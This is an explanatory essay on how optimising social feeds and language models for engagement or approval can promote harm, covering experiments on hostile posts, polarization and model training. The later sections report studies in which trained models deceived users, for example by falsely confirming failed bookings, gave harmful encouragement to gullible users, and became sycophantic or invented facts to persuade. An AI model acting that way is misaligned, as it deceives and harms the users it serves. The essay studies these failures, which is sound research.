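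The hateful post attracted the most additional clicks and was the least entertaining. People also wanted slightly more money to read similar posts, though that result disappeared when the researchers left out an early pilot group. A recommender trained on these clicks would promote the hateful post over the one about Mondays, and training a language model to write posts that people click on would favor hateful posts in the same way.

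Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think that toxic posts arouse curiosity. A reader who sees an outrageous statement wonders how others replied. If so, curiosity is what leads to the click and hostility is only one way to arouse it:

*harm to the target ← outrageous statement → curiosity about the replies → click*

The post about Mondays was a poor test of this because everyone can guess the replies. A fairer test would use a harmless post that makes readers just as curious about the comments as the hateful one does, such as "I have eaten nothing but soup since 2019." If that post got as many clicks, a feed could arouse the same curiosity without hostile posts.

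### Who pays for the attention

Whether a platform looks for such substitutes depends partly on how it earns money. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains that an ad-funded business needs users to view or click on as many ads as possible. Such a business benefits from the time users spend on the site, even if they later regret spending it.

In *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024), a harmful post makes the user worse off but can also make further time on the platform more attractive. For example, someone may dislike seeing an insult and then feel unable to leave without reading the replies.

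A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. Let q be the hours a user spends on the platform each day, and let h run from 0 (no hostile posts) to 1 (as many as the platform can find). Suppose that the user's benefit is

V = (1 + 0.2h)q − q²/2 − 0.5h.

The first term reflects how much more absorbing each hour is when there are hostile posts to follow up. The second reflects the other things the user could be doing, and the third reflects the unpleasantness of seeing the posts. The user can't control h, so the best choice is to spend 1 + 0.2h hours on the feed.

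| | No hostile posts | As many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a day | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Benefit to the user | 0.50 | 0.22 |

A platform that earns a fixed amount per hour from advertisements makes 20% more by showing hostile posts. A platform that charges a subscription can't charge users more than the benefit they get, so showing hostile posts lowers the most it can earn by 56%. The platforms have opposite incentives, even with the same users and posts, because only the first earns more when users spend more time on it.

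Advertisers could change this by refusing to appear next to hostile posts. In the example, the price of an advertisement would have to fall by more than a sixth to cancel the gain. Real advertisers may not keep up that pressure. Many said they were worried about their brands after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022. The average price of a thousand advertisements there fell from $1.75 that year to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 by 2024.

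Subscriptions aren't a complete solution either. In the online appendix to their paper, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues allow for users who value a platform more when other people are active on it. Hostile posts can then have a second effect, raising what subscribers will pay by keeping other users there for longer. A platform with many subscribers who don't mind the price much may therefore profit from hostile posts. The appendix also shows that a platform funded by advertising can profit from showing hostile posts while publicly removing some of them, if users like to see rule-breakers punished. Visible moderation is therefore weak evidence that a company has stopped benefiting from hostile posts.

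Competition might also discourage harmful content, since unhappy users can leave. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models a dominant platform and a smaller rival. In the model, only some users consider the effects of harmful content when they choose a platform.

Suppose the dominant platform earns $10 a month from each user with a mild feed and $15 with a harsh one, but the harsh feed drives away every user who is aware of the harm. With 100 users, of whom 40 are aware, the harsh feed earns $900 and the mild one $1,000, so the platform keeps its feed mild. If a rival attracts 20 of the aware users anyway, the mild feed earns only $800 while the harsh one still earns $900, so the platform switches to the harsh feed and the users who stay are worse off. Banchio and colleagues therefore find that weakening a dominant platform's advantage can hurt users if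 it leads some of them to leave. When few users are aware of the harm, the dominant platform's feed is already as harsh as possible, and weakening its advantage doesn't help them. Making more users aware reduces harmful content, but it may also lead everyone to join the dominant platform once its feed improves.

Both models rest on the assumption that harmful content increases the time people spend on a platform. If a feed can hold attention equally well without that content, the platform gains nothing by showing it, whichever of the two ways it makes money.

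### Promoting other posts instead

Researchers can look for such a feed by ranking better posts higher. Bridging-based ranking, for example, favours posts that people on opposing sides both value. Suppose that 80% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans would approve of a post mocking Republicans, while 40% of each would approve of a post about a town rebuilding its school after a flood. Ranking by average approval puts the mocking post first, at 42.5% to 40%. Ranking by the lower of each post's two figures puts the school post first, at 40% to 5%.

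Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested this idea and several others on Facebook, X and Reddit. They randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users to see either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 American presidential election. Three of the alternatives came from a competition among researchers. In each case, a browser extension took the first 30 to 50 posts the platform served, then reordered, replaced or added to them.

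The main outcome was affective polarization, which means liking one's own party's supporters more than the other party's. The last column gives the change in standard deviations.

| Alternative feed | What it did | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | No clear change |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity | −0.042 |
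| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that went against stereotypes of the two parties | No clear change |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | No clear change |
| Add News | Inserted news on relevant topics from 95 credible outlets with varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points. This change is small, but the gap has been growing by only about 0.6 points a year. People felt warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with opponents or support for political violence.

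Two of the feeds differed only in whether they moved hostile posts down, and polarization fell clearly only in the one that did. But the difference between the two feeds could be due to chance, so this is weak evidence that promoting kind posts isn't enough to reduce polarization.

The effects on time depended on the platform. The next table sets them beside the results of hiding toxic posts, in minutes per day.

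| Platform | Toxic posts hidden | Average of the five alternative feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | −1.31 | −0.37 |
| X (Twitter) | −0.35 (could be chance) | +0.32 |
| YouTube | −0.61 | Not included |
| Reddit | Not included | −0.20 |

The subtitle of the paper by Stray and colleagues promises less polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement". That was true on X, where people spent more time and became less polarized, but not on Facebook or Reddit. In the earlier example of five joke-writing systems, X's own feed would be system D, which other systems beat on both measures. One possible reason is that X's published weights reward predicted replies far more than likes, so the algorithm may choose posts that provoke a reply from a few people over posts that keep everyone reading.

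The exception was Diverse Approval, the alternative closest to bridging in the strict sense. It reduced time on X, so the gain there came from other changes to the feed. It had no clear effect on the other two platforms.

Users' experiences on the platforms got worse overall, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index, mainly because of the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes feeds. Both added posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow, and news is often unpleasant. The feed that moved hostile posts down didn't clearly worsen users' experiences, so it is the most promising of the five for reducing hostility without annoying them.

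### Turning hostility up and down

Testing both more and less hostility in a feed gives stronger evidence about what the hostility does. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility towards political opponents or disregard for democratic norms. For about a week, the experiment moved these posts up in some people's feeds and down in others'. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans took part during the 2024 campaign.

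Seeing more of these posts made people feel colder towards the other party, and seeing fewer made them feel warmer. Stray and colleagues put the improvement at about 2.1 points out of 100, slightly more than in their own study. The hostile posts themselves were probably the cause, since any other disturbance from rearranging the feed should have affected both groups in the same way.

Several other changes to feeds had no effect on polarization, perhaps because none of them selected posts for their hostility. In experiments with Meta, researchers gave people chronological feeds, removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, and political attitudes stayed the same. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched X's algorithm on for some users and off for others, and affective polarization didn't change.

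### A less extreme feed on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build feeds, so William Brady and colleagues could write their own ranking programs. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes how they randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of extreme users who post a lot.

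Before the election, the engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed, and nearly 80% more afterward. It also led people to think their network disliked the other party more. The feed with less influence from extreme users contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election people who had it enjoyed Bluesky more.

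Brady argues that the trade-off between removing divisive posts and keeping users may be overstated. His experiment supports this for enjoyment but is weaker evidence about attention. According to the supplement to the published paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), participants had to log in twice a day and like, share or post something at least three times a week. Those who followed these rules would have kept using the feed even if they found it dull.

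The three feeds also didn't differ significantly in how much people posted, liked or shared. Similarly, in the experiment that hid toxic posts, time on Facebook fell but likes and posts didn't clearly change. Counting only likes would have missed the loss in either experiment.

It isn't certain that less hostility made the feed more enjoyable. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) says the new algorithm only reduced the reach of the loudest accounts, without selecting posts by content. According to Northwestern, it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. In either case, people saw fewer posts from the same few accounts and may have enjoyed the variety.

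### Why hiding posts cost more than reordering them

The results on X may not conflict. The experiment that hid toxic posts estimated a loss of 0.35 minutes a day, with a margin of error from a loss of about 2.3 minutes to a gain of about 1.6. The much larger experiment by Stray and colleagues found a gain of 0.32 minutes, which is well inside that range. The experiment that hid toxic posts had 742 people, too few to detect a change that small.

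The Facebook results are harder to reconcile. The range runs from a loss of about 0.5 minutes to 2.1 minutes, so the smaller loss of 0.37 minutes falls just outside it. The range is probably too narrow, for the same reason that weakened the overall result, but other differences between the experiments may also have mattered.

One of these is the dose, meaning how much a feed reduced users' exposure to hostile posts. Hiding a post removes it completely, but two of the five alternative feeds only reordered posts. A user who scrolled through all 50 posts in one of those feeds still saw every insult the platform had chosen, and so got almost no treatment. The dose was limited on Bluesky too, because the researchers filtered hate speech out of the posts they collected before building any of the feeds. Their comparison therefore provides little evidence about the kind of post that attracted the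 most extra clicks in the survey experiment.

The replacement content differed too. When the extension hid a Facebook post, the next post moved up, which the platform had predicted would be less engaging. In a short comment section there might be nothing to move up. The alternative feeds drew on 30 to 50 posts that the platform had already selected for engagement and put chosen ones at the top, including posts that a program had picked for curiosity or good reasoning. Better replacements didn't prevent the loss of time on Facebook, but they may have reduced it.

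The results also depend on who the participants are. Hiding toxic posts reduced engagement most among users whose feeds had been the most toxic beforehand. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited mainly through advertisements on Twitter, where posts were on average almost twice as toxic as on Facebook, and may have attracted more people who like arguments. Stray and colleagues recruited through survey companies.

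Extensions also reach only part of what people see. Participants in the hiding experiment reported doing about 61% of their Twitter use and 56% of their Facebook use on a desktop computer. Counting phone use, the extension hid about 4% of everything they saw on Twitter and 3% on Facebook. A platform that made the same change everywhere would probably have larger effects on attitudes and time spent.

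It would also change what people write. The treated users in that experiment became less toxic, so their friends would see fewer insults and might write fewer in turn. Politicians and journalists who write for attention would learn that insults no longer get them attention. An extension on a few thousand computers can't produce either effect, and both might eventually provide better posts to replace the hostile ones.

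### What disappears along with the hostility

So far, the main drawback of hiding hostile posts has been that users spend less time on the platform, which matters more to the platform than to them. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up experiment that hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and tracked anxiety and depression in 664 people using standard questionnaires. Hiding the posts worsened symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations and raised the share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either questionnaire by about 12 percentage points.

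This time the researchers included a group whose extension hid the same proportion of posts at random. That group's mental health didn't change, so gaps in the feed can't explain the result. The result also held in two rounds of the experiment, only one of which took place during an election campaign. Symptoms were still higher six weeks after the main period ended.

The most likely explanation is that people lost touch with others. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, more than twice the effect on symptoms. The harm was greater for people who saw more posts from ordinary users and fewer from celebrities and organisations. It was also clear among people who mainly used Facebook or X, but close to zero among those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics more than friendships. Hiding a friend's furious post about being laid off also hides the news that the friend has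 lost a job.

People who identified with a party also suffered more than independents. When the researchers could tell which party a hidden political post favoured, it was usually the user's own. This agrees with the audit by Milli and colleagues, in which readers asked for fewer attacks on their own side but about as many on the other. Some of the hostile posts in a feed come from people whose company users value.

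The hostility and the contact that users value both come from a friend's post, but the hostility may add nothing to the contact. A substitution test could use a language model to rewrite the post without the insults, then measure loneliness and time spent. If neither changed, the drawbacks of hiding hostile posts came from hiding the whole post. Rewriting would create another problem, since users would be reading words their friends hadn't written. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest simpler changes, such as a warning label that lets users decide whether to open a toxic post, or lighter moderation of friends than of influencers and institutions. A label might make users more curious about the post, though, so a platform would have to test whether it reduces hostility.

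### Signals other than engagement

Platforms can ask users what they value, as Facebook does with its "worth your time" surveys, or offer a button to stop similar recommendations. Milli and colleagues point out that platforms rarely get such feedback, so feeds still mainly optimise for engagement.

Researchers have tried to learn more from the few answers users give. One method counts passive behaviour only as far as it predicts what users say they want. If people who linger on posts about car crashes usually say they don't want more of them, lingering on such a post no longer counts in its favour. Another method models when people return to the platform, on the assumption that returning reflects a more considered choice than continuing to scroll.

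These signals could correct the mistake of treating every click as approval, as with the hateful post that people opened but didn't enjoy. They can't detect harm to anyone except the reader. A user who enjoys contempt for the other party may say so in a survey and come back the next morning. A platform that wants less contempt therefore has to measure hostility separately and give it its own weight.

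Some of the researchers behind the Prosocial Ranking Challenge now want to try this outside an experiment. Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes GreenEarth, their project to build open-source software that will let users of Bluesky and related apps choose or create such feeds. Unlike most participants in the experiments, these users will have chosen the feed themselves and can stop using it if it bores them.

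## What happens when a model is trained on the quality alone?

A feed can only select from posts that already exist. Training a language model also selects among outputs, but the model then produces more outputs like the selected ones. A rare fault can therefore become common if it appears slightly more often in high-scoring outputs than in the rest, even if nobody asked for it or noticed it.

### How a rare fault spreads

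Suppose 1% of a model's sales pitches invent a detail about the product, and such a pitch beats an honest one 60% of the time. Developers repeatedly compare pitches in pairs and train the model to write like the winners. If the model copies the winners perfectly, a share p of inventive pitches becomes

p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6

in the next round. The first term covers pairs in which both pitches invent something, and the second covers pairs in which only one does. The share grows from 1% to about 6% after ten rounds and 29% after twenty.

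The original pitches show almost no link between inventing details and success. If scores follow a bell curve, the correlation is only about 0.04, because so few pitches invent anything. By the twentieth round it is about 0.16, although an invented detail helps no more than before. A weak correlation in ordinary outputs can therefore mean that the harm is rare, even if it raises the score a good deal when it occurs.

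Honest improvements spread in the same way, but they are limited by the number of attractive facts in the product description. Once the model mentions them all, inventing another may be the easiest way left to score higher, and a scorer that has never seen the description can't check whether the new claim is in it.

### Approval from users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how easily training finds such a route. They trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Llama already had safety training and almost always behaved well at the start. Training could find harmful replies only through random variation in what Llama wrote.

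Within a few rounds of training, Llama was encouraging violence and drug use when users wanted encouragement. When a booking tool failed, Llama told users their booking had gone through, because users rated it badly if it admitted the error.

The researchers had set up the simulated users to reward these replies, so the harm produced the approval by design. The results show that training on approval will produce harmful replies if they earn approval, but they don't show how many real people would reward such replies.

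In another version, only 2% of the users seeking therapy rewarded harmful encouragement. Harmful advice was a bad strategy on average, but Llama learned to give it to those users and behaved appropriately with the rest. It could identify the 2% from their background descriptions, which suggested, for example, that they were gullible. Its scores on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) didn't change. Measuring the correlation between harm and approval across all users would also have missed the problem, since the two went together only in a small group.

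Blocking one harmful behavior can also lead training to produce another. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the booking data, Llama stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them.

### The GPT-4o update

Something similar happened five months later in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

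The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Before its release, the new version generally did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it because of the users' response. OpenAI couldn't have detected the sycophancy from that response, since it measured much the same approval that the new reward was meant to increase.

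The episode is weaker evidence about cause than Williams and colleagues' experiment, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Neither statement includes figures for sycophancy or approval before and after, so outsiders can't tell whether withdrawing the update reduced approval, or by how much.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

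In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for the same problem in persuasive writing. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to these sources.

For each source, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 characters, chose between them. One method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model on the message that most characters preferred. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict what the characters had thought of each message.

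El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original version, using 1,024 new sources per task. The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Gain | Harm | Before → after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | +0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% → 1.27% | +40% |
| Llama, sales | +5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14% |
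| Qwen, elections | +3.0 | Disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% | +27% |
| | | Populist language | 26.69% → 29.87% | +12% |
| Llama, elections | +4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26% |
| | | Populist language | 23.02% → 24.97% | +8% |
| Qwen, social media | +7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% | +189% |
| | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% → 1.86% | +16% |
| Llama, social media | +2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% → 5.53% | −29% |
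| | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 0.98% → 1.37% | +40% |

The relative changes sound alarming partly because most of the harms were rare. The 189% rise is from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. The abstract also combines figures from different runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, where misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. Its election figures also mix the two models.

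A message counted as disinformation if GPT-4o found a number in it that wasn't in the source. This measure would include correct figures from elsewhere and miss false claims that had no number. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80.

With about a thousand messages per task, most of the rises in the table are small enough to be due to chance. The clear exception is disinformation in Qwen's posts. El and Zou report margins of error, but these come from running the checker three times, so they don't show how much a new set of messages would differ. Still, harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons across both training methods, which is harder to attribute to chance, even though the comparisons aren't independent.

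Real participants also preferred Llama's pitches after training with text feedback to its original ones, in 520 of 925 choices (56%). This makes the gain in persuasiveness more believable, but it doesn't show whether the misrepresentation contributed to it.

### The cases that don't fit

After rejection fine-tuning, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57%, from 0.91% to 1.43%, while its win rate rose by only 0.1 points. The extra misrepresentation amounts to about five more pitches in 1,024. Even if it turned each of those from an even contest into a certain win, the win rate would rise by only about 0.3 points, so the small change in win rate is weak evidence of whether misrepresentation helps sales.

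The same arithmetic is more informative for Qwen's social media posts. Text feedback raised the share with invented numbers by 3.1 percentage points. If each of those additional posts went from an even chance of winning to a certain win, they would account for about 1.6 of the 7.5 points gained in win rate. Roughly four-fifths of the gain must then have come from something else, and a developer could probably have kept most of it without the invented numbers.

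Llama's posts became more engaging while their disinformation fell, even though the training did not aim to separate the two. The fall may be partly due to chance. El and Zou repeated their experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Before training for either audience, Llama invented numbers in 7.78% of posts in the first experiment and 5.86% in the second. That difference is almost as large as the fall after training. But even if the true change was zero, Llama gained engagement without inventing more numbers.

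The links between appeal and other harms were also weaker with the second audience. Win rates usually rose more than with the first audience, but disinformation in campaign statements showed no average increase and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Populist language and misrepresentation still rose. If the harm itself produced the appeal, harm should have risen wherever appeal did, unless the two audiences had very different tastes.

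A more plausible shared cause is concrete detail. One trained model described a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone", though the product description never mentioned silicone. A named material makes a pitch more attractive whether or not it is correct, and the simulated customers chose between pitches without seeing the description:

*false claim ← detail missing from the source → concrete pitch → sale*

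One possible substitution test is to give the model fuller product descriptions. If it still won as often but invented less, it had been inventing facts because the descriptions lacked them, as may have happened in the persuasion experiments.

### Training models to be warm

A company can also teach a quality through examples, without rewarding anything. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) taught models warmth this way in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and asked GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies in a warmer style while preserving the facts. They then trained five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

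The tests covered trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task. The next table shows how many more errors the warm versions made.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
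| A mistaken belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The increases of 10 to 30 points reported in the abstract are thus larger than the average effect on plain questions. The warm models still did about as well as the originals on mathematics and refused harmful requests about as often. Only the smallest model, Llama 8B, lost much general knowledge.

To check whether any retraining would have done the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from three percentage points above those of the original models to 13 points below. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the comparisons.

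This is good evidence that the style of the replies mattered, but warmth was only part of that style. The rewriting instructions in the study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), called for informality and caring language, but also for reassurance and for "acknowledging and validating" the user's feelings. A model trained on thousands of validating replies may learn to validate beliefs as well as feelings. The cold instructions removed all of this at once and also called for efficient, information-focused answers, which may itself have improved accuracy.

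### Was it warmth or the way it was taught?

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) replied to the first study by adding a control it lacked. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on conversations from the same source, with ChatGPT's replies either unchanged or rewritten to be warm. They also trained warm versions on 4,803 questions that resembled the tests.

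The table gives the average change across the three models, with accuracy and honesty in percentage points. The honesty test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states.

| Test | Original replies | Warm replies | Warm replies to test-like questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 | −5.7 | −0.7 |
| Trivia | −7.0 | −6.7 | −1.0 |
| Medical knowledge | −5.0 | −5.3 | 0.0 |
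| Honesty under pressure | −3.3 | +5.0 | −15.0 |
| Empathy in counselling (1 to 5) | −0.50 | +0.60 | −0.05 |

Training on the original replies reduced accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem was the mismatch between long, varied conversations and short factual questions. Models trained on the warm replies scored 1.1 points higher on empathy than those trained on the original replies. Warmth itself therefore seems to have reduced factual accuracy little, if at all, in these models.

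In the last column, accuracy hardly changed, but the counselling score didn't improve either, so by that measure training preserved accuracy without adding warmth. Warm training did better on Shi and colleagues' other measures of empathy. Honesty fell in all three models, by 9 to 23 points. It rose by 2 points on average in versions that learned to use a warm tone for emotional questions and a direct, firm or professional one elsewhere. However, there was no version with an unaltered tone, so it isn't clear how much of the fall in honesty came from warmth.

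The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on larger models, while Shi and colleagues used only small ones, which may lose knowledge more easily whatever tone they are trained on. Shi and colleagues also trained on nearly ten times as many conversations. Their unaltered replies came directly from ChatGPT, but the warm ones had gone through another model, which may have improved them in ways that hid some of the damage from warmth. Running both controls on the same large model would help settle the matter.

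Shi and colleagues' experiments with instructions alone give another reason to think the loss of accuracy depends on how a model is taught to be warm. They gave Llama 3.1 8B either a strongly empathetic instruction of their own or one based on the earlier study. The empathy scores were almost the same, 4.69 and 4.67, but accuracy on common misconceptions fell from 74.3% under a plain instruction to 67.7% with the first and 57.9% with the second.

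A reply can be both warm and honest. *FIGS* (2026) used pairs of replies with the same warm opening and the same reasoning, where one ended in the justified conclusion and the other agreed with the user. It also gives examples of warm replies that an existing test marks as sycophantic but a more careful judge does not. Such a test would overstate the link between warmth and sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this problem in their main results by checking answers against known facts.

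Models may nonetheless have learned to associate warmth with agreement. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) asked 13 models to play various characters and found that nine of the models were more sycophantic when playing more agreeable characters. One model showed the opposite pattern, and models were often less sycophantic when playing a character than when not playing one.

In most of this research, models learned warmth from examples or instructions, so the results don't show what happens when training rewards warmth directly. Shi and colleagues tried that with Qwen2.5-7B, using a reward based mainly on another model's ratings of empathy. The counselling score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while trivia accuracy fell from 35% to 29% and honesty under pressure from 26% to 20%. Scores on mathematics and the test of common misconceptions didn't change. This was a single run without a control that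 rewarded some other quality, so the losses could have come from the extra training rather than from rewarding empathy.

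## Can training on both goals at once separate them?

When the reward measures only persuasiveness or approval, nothing in training discourages a harm that happens to raise the score. Developers can change that by measuring the harm too and subtracting it:

reward = quality − λ × harm.

### A price on harm

In the earlier table of five joke-writing systems, λ is how many points of funniness a system must gain to make up for one more stereotypical joke in every hundred. When λ is 1, system B scores 62 − 10 = 52 and system C scores 70 − 20 = 50, so B wins. When λ is 0.5, C wins by 60 to 57.

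| λ | Highest-scoring system | Funniness | Jokes that stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | E | 74 | 40% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | C | 70 | 20% |
| 0.8 to 2.4 | B | 62 | 10% |
| Above 2.4 | A | 50 | 5% |

Someone has to choose λ, because neither the jokes nor the ratings determine it. The choice is also hard to explain to outsiders, because a reward model's scores have no natural unit.

Changing λ only moves a developer along the frontier. A developer who starts with system D will improve on both measures at any λ between 0.2 and 2.4 by moving to C or B, but those systems were already known. To move the frontier outwards, training has to produce a system that no known system matches on both measures.

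### A limit on harm

Many developers would find it easier to agree on a limit, such as stereotypes in no more than 10% of jokes. Training can then maximise quality subject to harm ≤ d, where d is the limit. The usual method keeps the weighted reward but adjusts the price after each round, for example by

new λ = old λ + η × (harm − d),

with λ never falling below zero. If 25% of the jokes stereotype and η is 0.02 per percentage point, λ rises by 0.3 after the first round. It keeps rising until harm meets the limit, and falls again if harm drops below it. In the vector model, a limit that allows no extra harm leaves at most the fraction sin θ of the gain, however cleverly training enforces it.

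*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to chatbots. Crowdworkers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed on 69% of the helpfulness comparisons and 67% of the safety ones, but on only 62% when they gave one overall preference. The researchers trained one model to predict helpfulness and another to predict harm, then used both to train Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot.

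After three rounds, crowdworkers marked 2.5% of answers harmful, down from 53%. People also rated the final model 364 Elo points more helpful than the original, which implies that they would prefer its answers about 89% of the time. But Alpaca-7B started out like system D, with plenty of room for improvement, and helpful answers usually don't require anything harmful.

The more demanding comparison was between the adjustable λ and seven fixed values, from 0.01 to 100. The highest and lowest values improved one goal but worsened the other, and even the middle values, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjustable λ. GPT-4 judged this comparison, which covered only the first round. When a frontier never curves inward, for any limit there is some fixed λ with the same best solution, so the adjustable λ may have won partly because the researchers tried only seven fixed values.

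The limit applies to the average harm across answers, so a model can meet it with many very safe answers and a few very harmful ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that address this. HC-RLHF requires high confidence that the model meets the limit, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of harm. SafeDPO instead simplifies training by replacing reinforcement learning with supervised learning, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

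### Compromises that a price can't find

Suppose a new system, F, has a funniness of 65 and uses stereotypes in 15% of its jokes. It is funnier than B and stereotypes less than C, so it belongs on the frontier. But F scores higher than B only if λ is below 0.6, and higher than C only if λ is above 1, so no value of λ gives F the top score. On a graph, F lies in a dent in the frontier, just below the straight line from B to C.

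A developer who compares finished systems can find F by choosing the funniest one with at most 15% stereotypes. Training with an adjustable λ may miss F, because it maximises a weighted sum at every moment. The value of λ could swing back and forth, favouring B and then C.

*Harmony Harness* (2026) describes an alternative, Tchebycheff weighting, which scores each system by its largest shortfall from an ideal. If the ideal is a funniness of 74 with 5% stereotypes, F falls short by 9 points on funniness and 10 percentage points on stereotypes. With equal weights, its largest shortfall is 10, compared with 12 for B and 15 for C, so F ranks first. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, warn that fixed versions of this method often make reinforcement learning unstable.

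Missing F may not matter much, because a developer who uses B for half the jokes and C for the other half gets an average funniness of 66 with 15% stereotypes, which is better than F. Language models already choose their words partly at random, so they can learn mixtures like this. A dent matters more when every output has to meet the same standard.

### Filtering the candidates

Best-of-n selection can reduce harm without retraining. A program writes several jokes, discards the harmful ones and keeps the funniest of the rest. If funniness follows a bell curve, the best of 16 independent jokes is on average 1.77 standard deviations funnier than a typical joke, and the best of 8 is 1.42 funnier. If half of the 16 are harmful but no funnier than the others, discarding them lowers the average funniness of the selected joke by about 0.34 standard deviations. Writing 32 jokes leaves 16 harmless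 ones and recovers the loss, but takes more computing time.

The loss grows when the harmful jokes are better. Throughout the next table, half of the jokes are harmful, and harmful and harmless jokes vary equally in quality around their own averages.

| Average advantage of harmful jokes | Best of all 16 | Best of the 8 harmless | Cost of filtering | Jokes needed to recover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
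| None | 1.77 | 1.42 | 0.34 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 2.07 | 1.42 | 0.65 | 64 |
| 1.0 | 2.48 | 1.42 | 1.05 | About 180 |

Recovery is always possible here because harmless jokes can be as funny as harmful ones, though fewer of them are. If the harm itself made jokes funny, harmless jokes would all fall below some level of funniness, however many attempts were made.

Filters also make mistakes, and selection magnifies them. Suppose the filter misses one of the eight harmful jokes. That joke is selected 11% of the time if it comes from the same bell curve as the eight harmless ones, and 36% if harmful jokes average one standard deviation funnier.

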